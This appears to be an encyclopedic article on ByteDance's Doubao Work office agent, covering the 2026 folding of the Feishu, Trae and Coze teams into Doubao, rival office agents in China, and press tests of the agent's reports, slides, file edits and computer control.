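# Doubao Work and ByteDance's merger of the Trae and Coze teams into Doubao

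## The products involved and why China's technology companies turned to office agents

Doubao Work is an AI agent for office work that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released on August 25, 2026. It shares its name with ByteDance's Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China. It can use the chats, documents and calendars that companies keep in Feishu, ByteDance's workplace platform. The day before the release, news broke that ByteDance was moving the teams behind Trae, a coding tool, and Coze, a platform for building AI agents, into the group that makes Doubao. 财经杂志's *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026), a report from the business magazine Caijing, credited the news to the technology site 36Kr. ByteDance responded that it wanted to coordinate its products and engineering better, and that the change would not affect existing users' rights.

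### What an office agent does

An office agent is an AI program that takes a work goal, splits it into steps, uses software tools to carry them out, and returns a finished result. A chatbot replies to messages and leaves the rest of the work to the user.

DoNews' *份额第一却被字节下线* gives the example of a short news brief that someone sends to colleagues every morning. A person using a chatbot searches for the articles, removes the duplicates, pastes in the rest and asks for a summary. If the person asks an agent for the brief, it runs the searches, removes the duplicates, sorts the stories by subject and writes the document.

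The preset workflow, which made Coze's name, is a halfway form. Someone who knows the job lays out the steps on a screen in advance (which sources to search, which dates to keep, what a summary must contain), and the model fills in some of them. According to DoNews, workflows and agents differ in who decides what happens next. The builder of a workflow decides beforehand, whereas an agent picks its tools and looks up information as the task unfolds. If two articles give different revenue figures for the same company, a workflow needs a rule written for that case, but an agent can look for the company's own accounts.

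Errors are easier to trace in a workflow, though. If the brief misses an important story, the user can check each step's output to see whether the search failed to find it, the filter deleted it or the model left it out.

Doubao Work is an agent. 龙's *字节加入企业办公Agent大战* summarises ByteDance's description of it as a program that breaks down the user's goal, calls tools and works through complex jobs, and that can, with permission, operate the user's browser and computer across different programs.

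### Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine

ByteDance launched Doubao in August 2023 as a chatbot for the general public, and also uses the name for the family of models behind it. A dedicated product team under the executive Zhao Qi runs the chatbot. Two years after its launch, it had 157 million monthly active users, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile cited in Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*. By June 2026, QuestMobile counted 382 million, compared with 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek (Caixin, *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao*, 2026).

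Most of those people did not use Doubao for work. They typically came to ask a question, do a quick search, write something short, or make a picture or a song, according to *豆包收费，别掉进Grok的坑里* (2026), an analysis on the business site Huxiu. Doubao could also make slides and small apps, but the article called these functions shallow.

Feishu started as ByteDance's internal tool. The whole company was using it for chat and collaboration by November 2018, and in April 2019 ByteDance began selling the international version, Lark, abroad. KrASIA's *What is ByteDance's new enterprise product Volcano Engine all about?* compared it to a mixture of Slack, Google Docs, Dropbox and Skype, and noted that ByteDance promoted it hard after the Covid-19 outbreak, when people began working from home. Because its customers are companies, it holds much of what an office agent needs to read. Until July 2026, Feishu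 was one of ByteDance's six main business units, and its head reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. Caixin (2026) reported that ByteDance then merged Feishu's product team with Doubao's and its sales and service staff with Volcano Engine.

Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, was another of the six units. It first appeared in late June 2020. When ByteDance publicly announced the brand a year later, the main attraction was the recommendation algorithm behind TikTok, which other companies could now pay to use. Cloud computing was still only planned. Euronews (2021) named the online retailer JD.com, the phone maker Vivo and the carmaker Geely among the first customers. Volcano Engine's main product is now access to the Doubao models, with usage measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes. In June 2026 it reported usage of more than 180 trillion tokens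 a day, over ten times the figure a year earlier. The research firm IDC put Volcano Engine's share of China's public-cloud market for model services at 49.5%, according to 环球网's *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (2026).

### Trae and Coze

Trae is the youngest of the five. ByteDance released it overseas first and brought out a Chinese version in March 2025. TMTPost's *ByteDance Launches Trae Domestic Version as "Smart Collaborative AI IDE"* (2025) described it as an integrated development environment, a program for writing and fixing code, with a built-in model that completes lines, explains code, repairs bugs and turns plain-language requests into software. Its users were programmers, and it was compared with Cursor, the American AI code editor. TMTPost's *ByteDance to Ban Third-Party AI Coding Tools, Promotes In-House Trae IDE* (2025) reported that ByteDance would begin phasing out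 its own staff's use of Cursor and similar outside tools on June 30, 2025, citing the risk of data leaks, and had told them to use Trae instead. Trae's team was outside the Doubao group until August 2026.

Coze came earlier and was aimed at people who could not program. They could use it to build a chatbot and publish it to Doubao, Feishu or WeChat. Flow, then a new AI department at ByteDance, developed it, according to China Money Network (2024). KrASIA's *ByteDance launches Coze, its new AI agent platform, in beta* dates its start to mid-2023, while DoNews dates the overseas launch to December 2023 and the Chinese launch to February 2024. The earlier date is probably when ByteDance began work on it internally, since Feng, in *TikTok owner ByteDance launches its answer to OpenAI’s GPTs*, noted that a bot-building platform was still only a plan in December. By June 2025 Coze had about 4.58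 million monthly visitors.

### How both products drifted into office work

Coze moved first, for commercial reasons. Its users had built thousands of chatbots by early 2024, but most of these had trouble attracting people and even more trouble keeping them. The exceptions were applications that did one specific task within someone's work routine, so the team turned to those. On April 18, 2025, it opened a test version of a new product that TechNode (2025) called Coze Space, which offered a general agent for work assignments and "expert" agents for particular fields.

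In some ways Coze Space was an early version of Doubao Work. Its developers had turned Feishu's documents, spreadsheets and databases into tools that an agent could call, so the agent could read and write company files directly with the user's permission. It could also draw up a plan and wait for approval before starting. A member of the team compared the general agent to an inexperienced intern, and tests by the Chinese outlet LatePost, which KrASIA published in English, support the comparison. Asked for American tariff rates on a list of goods, the agent got two right and gave outdated figures for the rest. A stock-market agent that ByteDance had developed with Huatai Securities took about 40 minutes to produce a report on how tariffs would affect the battery maker CATL. The report was mostly accurate but contained a few invented details.

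Coze 3.0 went further in June 2026, turning what had been a chatbot builder in 2024 into a shared workspace. People and agents talk in something like a group chat, where agents can also address each other. 钛媒体's *实测扣子3.0*, a hands-on test, brought two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, into a single project group. A team edition let colleagues build agents together in a common space, 钛媒体's *扣子已全量接入豆包大模型2.1* reported that month.

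Trae started as a coding tool and also moved into office work. An agent that can read a folder of code, plan a change, edit several files and check the result can do much the same with a folder of reports. ByteDance widened Trae's intended audience from developers to office workers in general and named the new product Trae Work.

By the summer of 2026, a company that wanted an agent to prepare a report could choose from at least five ByteDance products. It could use Trae Work, Coze, Aily (the agent Feishu had launched earlier that year), ArkClaw (a cloud-based agent from Volcano Engine), or a paid version of Doubao for complex office tasks, available since June 24.

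The duplication was wasteful, but the split between users and tools may have hurt ByteDance more. 虎嗅 argued in May, three months before the merger, that putting ByteDance's coding and work functions into Trae and Coze had left Doubao strong at entertainment but weak at the things people pay for. The user numbers support this argument. In the summer of 2025, Doubao had more than thirty times as many monthly users as Coze had visitors. The two counts come from different firms and may not use the same method, but a difference in method would not explain a gap that large.

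### Why the market moved in early 2026

ByteDance's rivals were also changing course, partly because of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through an ordinary chat app. It spread quickly among Chinese developers and businesses after the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026. CnTechPost's *ByteDance expands AI push with Feishu's answer to OpenClaw* (2026) cited figures from the OpenClaw-China community in which ByteDance's Feishu made up 65.2% of the chat tools that people in China had connected to OpenClaw. This percentage doesn't measure how many people used OpenClaw, but it shows that some were already using Feishu to direct an agent that ByteDance didn't own.

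The large companies responded within weeks. Feishu released Aily, and Volcano Engine offered ArkClaw. Tencent had QClaw, which operates a computer remotely, and WorkBuddy, an office agent it opened for public testing in March. OpenClaw also gave people a reason to pay for chatbot subscriptions. 虎嗅 listed the ability to "raise lobsters", Chinese slang for running an OpenClaw agent, among the differences between the paid plans of Kimi, a rival chatbot.

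The other cause was the price of winning chatbot users. For the same holiday, Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan (about $149 million) in cash to promote its chatbot Yuanbao. Alibaba put 3 billion yuan into free food, shopping and entertainment for users of Qwen. ByteDance bought an exclusive partnership with the Spring Festival Gala on state television, but *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (Lv, 2026) does not give the price.

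The spending drew users at first. Baptista (2026) reported in *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* that Qwen went from 7 million daily users to 58 million soon after its campaign began. Qwen later peaked at 73.5 million, while Doubao reached 145 million and Yuanbao 40.5 million. If Alibaba spent its whole budget, each extra daily user at the peak cost it about 45 yuan. After the campaigns ended, the apps fell in the download rankings, and according to Lv, far fewer people stayed or paid than the companies had hoped.

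That account fits some apps better than others. Yuanbao had just under 50 million monthly users in June, not many more than had opened it on its busiest day in February. Doubao kept growing, from 345 million monthly users in March to 382 million in June. For ByteDance, people using the app for free was a bigger problem than people leaving.

Free users cost an AI company much more than they cost a social network. Serving one more person a video feed costs almost nothing, and advertising pays for it, but every answer from a large model uses computing power. Tencent's adjusted operating profit in the first quarter was 75.6 billion yuan, and would have been 84.4 billion without five new AI products. The 8.8 billion yuan difference covers more than chatbots, because the five products include WorkBuddy, QClaw and a coding tool.

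Agents use even more computing power per task than chatbots, so moving to them makes sense only if customers pay. There was some reason to think they would. 虎嗅 cited an outside estimate that OpenAI earned $25 for each monthly user, while Anthropic, whose strength is coding, earned $211. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that WorkBuddy's users were staying and willing to pay, though he had an interest in presenting the product favorably. At ByteDance's staff meeting in August, Liang Rubo said that AI for productive work had developed faster than the company expected and that business customers now mattered more.

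Chinese companies are much less certain to pay on the American scale. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the enterprise AI firm AInnovation, told the news outlet Yicai that these companies are not yet in the habit of paying for software subscriptions. He said they buy to cut costs, not to try new technology.

The large companies still reorganised around office work. Alibaba combined QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong into Qwen Office and opened it for public testing on August 3. Tencent moved QClaw into the same organisation as WorkBuddy. ByteDance merged the Trae and Coze teams into Doubao three weeks after Alibaba's launch.

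## How ByteDance merged the teams

ByteDance combined the teams in two steps. On July 30 it split Feishu between Doubao and Volcano Engine, and on August 24 news came out that Trae and Coze were joining Doubao too. By the end of August, Zhao Qi, who had run only the Doubao chatbot's products until July, was in charge of nearly everything ByteDance made for office workers.

### July 30: Feishu is divided

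The email went out at 9:30 a.m., according to 中国企业家杂志's *飞书年入30亿，还是被豆包“收编”了* (2026). Feishu's and Doubao's product teams merged into a new Doubao product team under Zhao. Xie Xin, who had led Feishu since work on it began in 2016, would now report to Zhao.

Feishu's sales, marketing and customer-service staff went to Volcano Engine. Together they formed the Creativity Service Platform, under Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai. 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动To B战略升级*, named two Feishu executives who moved under Tan: head of sales Lin Chan and head of strategy and marketing Shi Zhijun. The platform sells access to ByteDance's models and subscriptions to its software. Feishu's customers kept their existing products and services.

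Xie lost the most rank. Xie had reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo, but now reported to Zhao, who reported to Zhu Jun, who was in charge of AI. 潮涌AI's *终于，张一鸣迎来了「豆包办公」时刻* (2026) quoted an employee who worked out that Xie had dropped to three levels below Liang. Zhao had a background in advertising, user growth and personnel, and had taken over Doubao's products only in September 2025.

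Costs might explain the demotion. 中国企业家杂志 cited reports that Feishu spent 3.2 to 4 billion yuan a year on staff, against annual recurring revenue of a little over 3 billion. Slow growth doesn't explain it, since Feishu's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than double that of a year earlier.

Signs of the change appeared months earlier. A rumour in February that Volcano Engine would absorb Feishu died down when the OpenClaw craze lifted Feishu's sales. In June Feishu's product team helped build an enterprise edition of Doubao, which some Feishu customers began testing. By mid-July Feishu's question-answering function had switched to Doubao.

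钛媒体's *字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化* (2026) called it ByteDance's largest reorganisation of its business-customer operations since 2021, and argued that agents had given the company a reason to do it. Feishu and Volcano Engine had always shared many customers and could pass sales leads to each other, but one sold collaboration software and the other cloud computing, and neither needed the other's product. An office agent needs Volcano Engine's models and computing power as well as Feishu's messages, documents and permissions. Alibaba had tried to join its cloud business to its workplace platform, DingTalk, in 2020, but some people in the industry later judged that attempt premature because the two products still worked well separately.

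### August 24: Trae and Coze follow

In July ByteDance left Trae and Coze in its engineering department. On August 24, 36Kr's AI publication, Intelligent Emergence, first reported that both teams were moving to Doubao. That afternoon 华尔街见闻's *TRAE、扣子并入豆包，字节将推统一办公品牌"豆包工作"* reported that ByteDance would combine Trae Work and Coze with Doubao's office functions. Trae's code editor and its command-line tool, which programmers operate by typing text commands, would continue as a line of coding products under the Doubao brand.

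The plan therefore split Trae in two. Trae's office agent did much the same job as Doubao's paid office mode, so there was a case for keeping only one. The code editor had no real equivalent in Doubao, and programmers who had built their work around it would have had little reason to want a chatbot instead.

Beijing Business Daily's *“豆包工作”上场* (2026) reported that the Trae and Coze product and operations teams would also answer to Zhao. It did not mention their engineers. There is also some doubt about where the teams sat before the merger. 钛媒体 had reported in July that the enterprise editions of Trae and Coze already belonged to Doubao for product and to Volcano Engine for sales. The two accounts can both be right if the enterprise editions moved earlier than the rest.

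| Person or team | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao Qi (Doubao products) | Reported to Zhu Jun | Same, with Feishu's products added in July and Trae's and Coze's in August |
| Xie Xin (Feishu) | Reported to Liang Rubo | Reports to Zhao Qi |
| Tan Dai (Volcano Engine) | Reported to Liang Rubo | Heads the Creativity Service Platform; reports to Liang Rubo as of December |
| Feishu's sales and marketing heads | Part of Feishu | Report to Tan Dai |
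| Trae and Coze product and operations teams | Engineering department | Report to Zhao Qi |

ByteDance announced the July changes itself and told Caixin that they would strengthen coordination between Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine. In August it gave reporters only its brief statement about coordination and users' rights, and Caixin obtained a similar one. Bloomberg also reported the Trae and Coze merger, according to eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026). ByteDance did not dispute the reports, and the launch the next day confirmed their prediction of a new brand. But the information about whom the Trae and Coze teams report to comes from the press, not from ByteDance.

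### Duplicated work, pooled engineers and one brand

Duplicated work justifies the merger most clearly in sales. 字母榜's *吞并飞书，豆包成“豆办”* (2026) described several ByteDance sales teams dealing with the same customer, which made for a poor experience. Moving those teams under Tan directly addresses this problem. The article also criticized Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine for building overlapping products and not sharing what they had developed. A merger makes this easier to stop but doesn't stop it automatically. In October, ByteDance put Trae's office agent and coding tool into one Trae application, according to TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026), so some of the overlap with Doubao Work remained after the merger.

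The reason ByteDance gave for the merger is closest to pooling engineers. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Beijing Business Daily that decisions would go through fewer layers and teams would cooperate more efficiently. He also thought ByteDance had moved from the July merger to the August launch about as fast as anyone in the industry could.

That speed is weak evidence for the August merger, though. ByteDance released Doubao Work one day after the news about Trae and Coze, so it must have done most of the development while the teams were still separate. Feishu's staff had also worked on the enterprise edition of Doubao before they joined Doubao's team. Separate teams could evidently build a product together, but they lacked a common boss below the top of the company who could decide, for example, which of two office agents to keep.

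The main argument for one brand is that Doubao had a far larger audience than Trae or Coze. 字母榜 pointed to OpenAI, which brought its coding tool Codex into ChatGPT and then saw Codex's users grow more than sevenfold in five months. That precedent is encouraging, but Codex was also improving quickly, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from greater visibility. Most people also knew Doubao as a free chatbot, which was less of a problem for ChatGPT. Keeping the code editor as a separate product line limits that risk among programmers, but office workers still get a product with the Doubao name.

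Feishu's team was already building for Doubao in June, so the ranking that the research firm Analysys published in July can't have started the merger, though it may have sped it up. The ranking gave Tencent's WorkBuddy 20.97 million visits in June and Trae 12.79 million. A popular explanation at the time was that Tencent had forced ByteDance to act, and Wallstreetcn's *Seizing the Enterprise Agent Gateway!* (2026) called the ranking the final straw.

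### Liang Rubo's plan to concentrate

Liang's explanation was broader than any of these. He had already talked about narrowing the range of ByteDance's businesses and concentrating on AI at an industry conference on June 23, as 财闻's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：收缩业务宽度，全面聚焦AI* (2026) reported. At the company's mid-year meeting on August 6, a week after the Feishu merger, he gave staff three principles, which translate roughly as "height first, a thick trunk, optimise for the long term".

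According to 财经天下's *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (2026), Liang used "height first" to mean creating value for society that did not exist before, and "thick trunk" to mean concentrating the company's effort on a few especially important, closely related things. For him, optimising for the long term means focusing on what users need and not reacting to every short-term swing. In AI, that includes continuing to develop ByteDance's own models.

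The trunk principle is the one that bears on the merger. Liang named three core businesses: AI, information platforms (such as TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin) and transaction services. Douyin is a trunk because its audience also supports online shopping and local services, and Liang hoped Doubao would become one too, according to 新浪财经's *字节跳动整合豆包、飞书与火山引擎，AI业务重点转向ToB生产* (2026). On this view, Feishu, Trae and Coze are branches, which helps to explain why ByteDance put a fast-growing workplace business under a chatbot.

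Liang also gave staff a more practical reason for the July merger, saying that AI at work had progressed faster than expected. Over 90% of Feishu's new customers were buying its AI products along with its other offerings. 虎嗅 reported that the centre of ByteDance's AI strategy was moving to business productivity. A week earlier, however, 字母榜 had written that ByteDance, unlike Tencent and Alibaba, did not treat office AI as its top project and saw it more as an extra service built on its AI. Liang's remark that business customers had become more important is consistent with both accounts.

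The plan leaves a large problem unsolved, because an office agent can plan a task only as well as its model can, and changing reporting lines will not improve the model. At the same meeting, Liang admitted that ByteDance's large language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026). ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had told the model team not to catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. National Business Daily quoted Liang as saying that the company should accept being behind for a while.

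### The end of "horse racing"

For years ByteDance, like its rivals, had let several teams build similar products and waited to see which did best, a practice people in the industry call horse racing. Wallstreetcn counted four office agents from ByteDance, not including ArkClaw, and three each from Tencent and Alibaba.

The method makes sense when nobody knows what a successful product will look like. In early 2026, an office agent might have grown out of a code editor, a chatbot builder, a workplace platform or a chat app, and ByteDance had a team trying each. ByteDance also had reason to trust its habit of launching many products. Zhang Nan, one of its early product leaders, developed two short-video apps, Douyin and Huoshan, and Douyin became one of the most successful apps in China. In August 2023, ByteDance started Hongguo, an app for short dramas. By October 2026, it accounted for 7.6%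 of the time people in China spent online, according to 25号观察's *字节无功臣* (2026). Hongguo's success is better evidence for trying many things than for having teams compete on the same thing, and these examples leave out the apps that failed.

Wallstreetcn listed the problems as duplicated spending, teams poaching each other's staff, and customers who could not tell which product was for them. Customer confusion is probably the most damaging of these in office software, because a company that picks the wrong agent has to retrain its staff and move its files and permissions, which is harder than deleting a video app.

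The obvious objection to stopping the race is that it was producing results. The best example is WorkBuddy, the Tencent product ByteDance was trying to catch. About ten people in Tencent's cloud business first built it as an internal tool, when few expected Tencent to lead in AI. If Tencent had settled on one official office agent at the start of 2026, it might never have released WorkBuddy.

Tencent's case also suggests the reply that a race should end once there is a winner. Tencent grouped QClaw with WorkBuddy after WorkBuddy had taken the lead, and Alibaba built its merged product on QoderWork, the agent its own staff preferred. ByteDance's choice fits this pattern less well. Trae was its highest entry in the June ranking, while Doubao's paid office mode went on sale only late that month. ByteDance picked the brand with the most users, but had little evidence yet that those users wanted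 an office agent from it.

Liang returned to the subject in a letter to all staff on December 8, which 25号观察's *梁汝波亲自下场，字节大换血* (2026) reproduces in full. Liang presented the change as a return to an older principle. In its first years ByteDance organised its core businesses by function, with shared teams for work such as engineering and algorithms, but it compromised on this as it expanded. Doubao, Jimeng (an image and video tool) and the sale of models to companies all need the same computing, training data, accounts and payment systems, so building these once costs less and lets specialists become better at them. Liang named Apple and TSMC as companies that also favour this structure.

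The letter also addresses the worry about lost experiments: ByteDance will keep a small number of compact teams to explore new ideas. Han Shangyou, a senior Douyin executive, moved to developing new AI businesses in the same round of changes. The small teams preserve some of the variety but not the competition, because they now need approval from the people who run the main product, or from Liang, before they can offer customers a rival to Doubao Work. Liang also gained more control over AI by taking direct charge of the large-model department, and Yicai reported that Tan Dai answers to Liang.

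Another objection is that Feishu's developers and salespeople no longer have the same boss, so a customer's complaint must pass through more people before it reaches someone who can fix the product. 钛媒体 noted that ByteDance already separated development from sales in this way for the enterprise editions of Trae and Coze. But those businesses were much smaller, and Feishu's customers depend on it for their daily work.

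An insider at DingTalk told Caijing that merging products was easier than uniting people. 字母榜's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026) reported that Trae, the model team and other ByteDance teams lost important staff in the second half of the year, some to start companies and some to large rivals. The article did not link the departures to the merger, and experienced AI staff had plenty of other offers in 2026. There was also a rumour that Xie Xin was leaving, which ByteDance called inaccurate and Xie called fake news.

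## How Doubao Work carries out a task

When Doubao Work came out on August 25, users could download it as a separate desktop program, switch to it inside the ordinary Doubao desktop app, or open it from Feishu. 新浪科技, in *豆包出了个新东西叫「豆包工作」，连上飞书那一下是真狠* (2026), tried both desktop versions and found the same skills and functions in each, except that the separate program has no chat page.

ByteDance's launch announcement has little detail on how a task proceeds from step to step, but reporters who tried the product that week described this more fully.

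### From request to finished report

*深度体验豆包工作48小时，我发现通用Agent搞不定的企业场景，它有了新解法* (智东西, 2026) gives the fullest example. The reporter wanted a study of the AI office industry up to 2026, first as a written report and then as slides.

The agent first loaded a built-in skill, or packaged procedure, for industry research. It drew up an outline covering market size, where in the supply chain the profits go, competition in China and abroad, technology, policy and trends. It then gathered material and wrote a Feishu document of about 25,000 Chinese characters, citing 47 sources.

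For the presentation, the agent picked a style to suit the content and made 14 slides one by one. Each had a headline stating a finding, a data table, source notes and speaker notes. Before delivering the files, it checked them for problems such as overflowing text and garbled characters.

These checks catch layout errors but not factual ones. 智东西 found the report well structured and somewhat useful as a reference, and thought the slides needed only small changes. The reporter did not mention checking the 47 sources.

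Users can step in while the agent is working. A panel beside the conversation shows each step and the file in progress. In *科技创业公司聘豆包Agent，我亲自带，实习期表现评价* (2026), a blogger who writes as 衣公子 and works at a precision-equipment start-up describes asking the agent which industries the company could sell to, then realising that the technical material was missing. The blogger interrupted the task and added the files, and the agent carried on from there.

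The agent asked few questions. 新浪科技 deliberately gave it a one-sentence request for slides introducing Sina Digital, a Sina outlet, without specifying a length or outline or providing any material. The agent immediately started searching the web. Coze Space, ByteDance's earlier agent, could show its plan and wait for approval. Starting without approval saves time on a simple job, but on a long one the user may not discover a misunderstanding until the end.

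### Changing one part of a file

Once a file exists, the user can select part of it and ask the agent to change only that part. The 智东西 reporter selected some information on a slide and asked for a flowchart. The agent redrew the information, checked the result and updated the file in the panel.

According to DoNews, ByteDance says Doubao Work can edit part of a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or web page without rewriting the rest, which saves time and computing power. Many other AI tools rewrite the whole file to change one sentence, and may spoil parts that were already right.

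The tech outlet 光子星球 tested this on launch day in *实测“豆包工作”* (2026). Its reporters first had the agent read all 116 articles they had saved online over three months and build a portfolio page with a summary and topic labels for each. They then asked for a new author description, a different label on the third article, and no other changes. When they moved the cursor over the page, the program showed the type of element under it, down to single HTML tags. The agent made both changes, and a screen-by-screen comparison found no others. The reporters rated this the best of the five functions they tried.

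### Pictures, web pages and apps

Doubao Work also makes images, videos, web pages and simple apps. It passes some of this work to specialised models. When 衣公子 wanted a one-page picture explaining why the start-up's technology could help several companies, the agent used Seedream, ByteDance's image model, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each company.

Doubao Work can combine several kinds of output in one web page. 智东西 asked for a travel-planning site for the Chinese city of Dali. The agent generated a banner, illustrations and close-ups of food, wrote the text, and assembled everything in HTML. The reporter then asked for a moving background, which a video model generated. The page took about five minutes to build.

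Unlike a page like this, an app has to store what people enter. ByteDance said in June that Doubao could build and publish web apps with their own databases and controls over who could open them. Its examples were fairly small systems, including event registration, customer feedback and project tracking. The launch-week reviewers spent more time on documents and web pages than on apps.

### Controlling the browser and computer

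Doubao Work operates other software in two ways. It can type commands into programs designed to accept them. For everything else, it reads an image of the screen, finds the buttons and text boxes, and moves the mouse and types as a person would.

The second way is slower but works with almost any program. 智东西 suggested using it for expense claims and other repetitive forms, and for old company systems that have no API for other programs to connect to.

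For its own test, the site had the agent do a chore its reporter often does, cropping conference photos so that only the presenter's slide remains. The dozens of photos were taken from different angles, so a script that cropped them all at the same coordinates would have failed on many of them. The agent examined each photo separately. It wasn't especially fast, but the slides were complete in the photos the reporter spot-checked.

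光子星球 gave the agent a task with more steps. It had to open the travel site Ctrip, find second-class seats on high-speed trains leaving Beijing for Shanghai between 9 a.m. and noon on September 5, and save the train numbers, journey times and fares in an Excel file on the desktop. The figures in the file matched Ctrip's.

The agent needs the user's explicit permission before it operates the computer. That permission can cover a wide range of tasks. In June, 龙 had Doubao tidy a folder, find the text for a particular date in one of the documents, and schedule a post on the outlet's official Weibo account, where a mistake could be public (*豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*).

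### Where the work runs

A task can run on the user's machine or on a remote one, and the user can give instructions from a phone.

| Option | What happens | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| User's own computer | The agent works in folders the user has opened to it and saves the results there | Sensitive files, or files that exist only on that machine |
| Windows virtual desktop | The agent works in a separate desktop on the same machine | Screen-based jobs while the user does something else |
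| Cloud computer | A remote machine does the work, even after the user's own is off | Long jobs, slow laptops and switching between devices |
| Phone control | The user sends instructions to a computer from the Doubao or Feishu app | Small jobs that come up away from the desk |

The virtual desktop lets the user keep using the computer while the agent works. The agent has its own mouse there, and the user can pause the agent, take over or undo its steps, according to 郑 (2026), in *豆包工作跳入AI办公“深水区”，是新插件还是新同事？*. The separate desktop also limits the damage the agent can do, because the user does not hand over the whole computer. During the Ctrip test, which ran in a separate browser inside the app, the reporters kept using their own browser and other programs.

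Work done on the user's own computer has to be continued there. When the blogger 衣公子 tried to continue such a conversation elsewhere, the blogger was told to go back to the desktop version. 衣公子 considered this safer for confidential work because the files stay on the machine. The files do stay there, but the language model almost certainly runs on a server, so any text the agent needs to read probably still leaves the computer.

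The blogger 衣公子 preferred the cloud computer for most work. It took the load off a lightweight laptop that had struggled with other agents, and 衣公子 could continue the same task on a phone, dictating corrections in a taxi.

Phone control is more limited because it needs the user's own computer to be on. 光子星球 locked a computer and used the Doubao phone app to ask the agent to sort the downloads folder into pictures, documents and compressed files. The agent put every file in the right group and sent back a list. The reporters still saw phone control as an emergency option and found the cloud computer more practical.

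The user can also schedule a task to repeat. 衣公子 asked Doubao Work for a Feishu table every Sunday with investment news in three fields, including machine vision and robotics.

### Skills, connectors and teams of agents

A skill contains instructions for when the agent should use a procedure and what steps to follow. 新浪科技 counted 87 skills in the menu six days after launch. Users can add one to the current conversation with a click, without installing it, and can also write their own. The 智东西 reporter had the agent turn the newsroom's routine for tracking planned articles into a skill, so that colleagues could run it without explaining the routine again.

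Connectors give the agent access to outside programs and data. At launch they included Feishu, NetEase's email, the financial data service Tonghuashun, and Feishu's two main rivals, DingTalk and WeCom. With the WeCom connector, the agent could send files to a company that doesn't use Feishu. 光子星球 reported a combined total of more than 200 skills and connectors, which can't be compared directly with the 87 skills in the menu.

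For larger jobs, the user can put several specialised agents into a team. Thirteen kinds were available on launch day. 光子星球 picked three and asked them to research a month of news about AI office tools, decide how to compare the products, and outline an article. A lead agent divided up the work, and the screen showed which agent was doing what. The reporters checked the news items and links in the outline and found none that were invented.

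The benefit of a team is harder to judge, because the reporters did not give the same job to a single agent. Several agents may separate research, analysis and writing more neatly, but they also have to pass information to each other, and can pass on early mistakes. These teams work for one user and are separate from the shared agents that have their own accounts in Feishu.

### From the June office mode to the November workbenches

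Much of this predates the name Doubao Work. On June 24, ByteDance added an "office task mode" to the paid version of Doubao. It could control the user's browser and computer, use skills, run scheduled tasks, design images and videos, and build apps. It also came with Feishu's documents, spreadsheets and slides. 董 (2026), in *500元一个月的豆包专业版贵不贵？*, used the mode to produce a daily news digest and a research report in PDF.

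By August the desktop version of Doubao also had a virtual desktop, phone control and a cloud computer. The Sina reporter had been testing these functions for a series of articles when ByteDance moved them into Doubao Work, which gave them their own brand and program. Doubao Work also replaced the enterprise edition of Doubao inside Feishu.

光子星球 credited Trae's team with improving computer control and Coze's team with supplying the skills and connectors. If that is right, the teams must have shared that technology before the merger.

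On October 14, ByteDance made it easier to switch from other AI tools by adding a function that imports preferences, skills, connectors, saved memory, projects and past conversations from ChatGPT, Claude Code and Trae Work. Users can continue an imported conversation with its context intact. The function works only with data stored on the user's computer, DoNews reported, and Doubao Work then copies the imported data to the cloud. The restriction to local data probably makes the function more useful to people coming from Claude Code, which keeps its records on the user's machine, than to people with years of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI stores online.

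The same update let users attach notes to part of an answer and branch into a new conversation to try another approach or model without losing the original conversation.

Doubao Work added workbenches for 21 professional settings on November 16. A workbench is a ready-made selection of skills, tools and common tasks for one kind of work, so users no longer have to know which of the dozens of skills to combine.

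How much a workbench adds depends on the profession. 新京报's *豆包工作独家上线“工作台”功能，首批覆盖金融、医疗、教育等21个专业场景* (2026) reported that the investment research workbench connects to data from Wind, Tonghuashun and Guotai Haitong if the user authorises access with an account. The teachers' version can turn a question into an interactive experiment with adjustable values, and searches the education site Xueke for similar questions. The doctors' version finds clinical guidelines and medical papers, and helps prepare material for patients. For designers, the program opens a canvas where they can compare versions and extend one idea to posters or packaging.

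Users can make a workbench by choosing skills and plug-ins and adding instructions, then share it. A team could use a shared workbench to give everyone the same starting point, much as the newsroom did with its skill for tracking articles.

### What went wrong, and how long tasks took

A 新浪科技 reporter asked the agent to collect colleagues' travel plans from a group chat and share them with the group. It sorted dozens of messages by person and posted the list, but got one date wrong. The reporter had mentioned a "Monday" event across several messages without saying which Monday. After a short correction, the agent withdrew its post and published a new one.

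That recovery impressed the reporter and saved some work. But the agent had guessed at an ambiguous date and sent the result to colleagues before anyone checked it. Withdrawing a message doesn't help colleagues who have already acted on it, for example by booking a train.

The slides about Sina Digital were well organised and included a page on a small subsidiary the reporter hadn't mentioned. But the logo on the cover had rough edges and was hard to see against the black background, and the pictures inside were plain. The reporter estimated that the agent had done 90% of the work.

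Designing a cover for a set of watch photos took over an hour and seven or eight versions. When the image service failed during the task, the agent tried adding the title to an earlier background, waited and tried again, then tried to generate the picture another way. None of this worked, so it reported the failure and suggested using an earlier version or coming back later. The same request succeeded once the service recovered.

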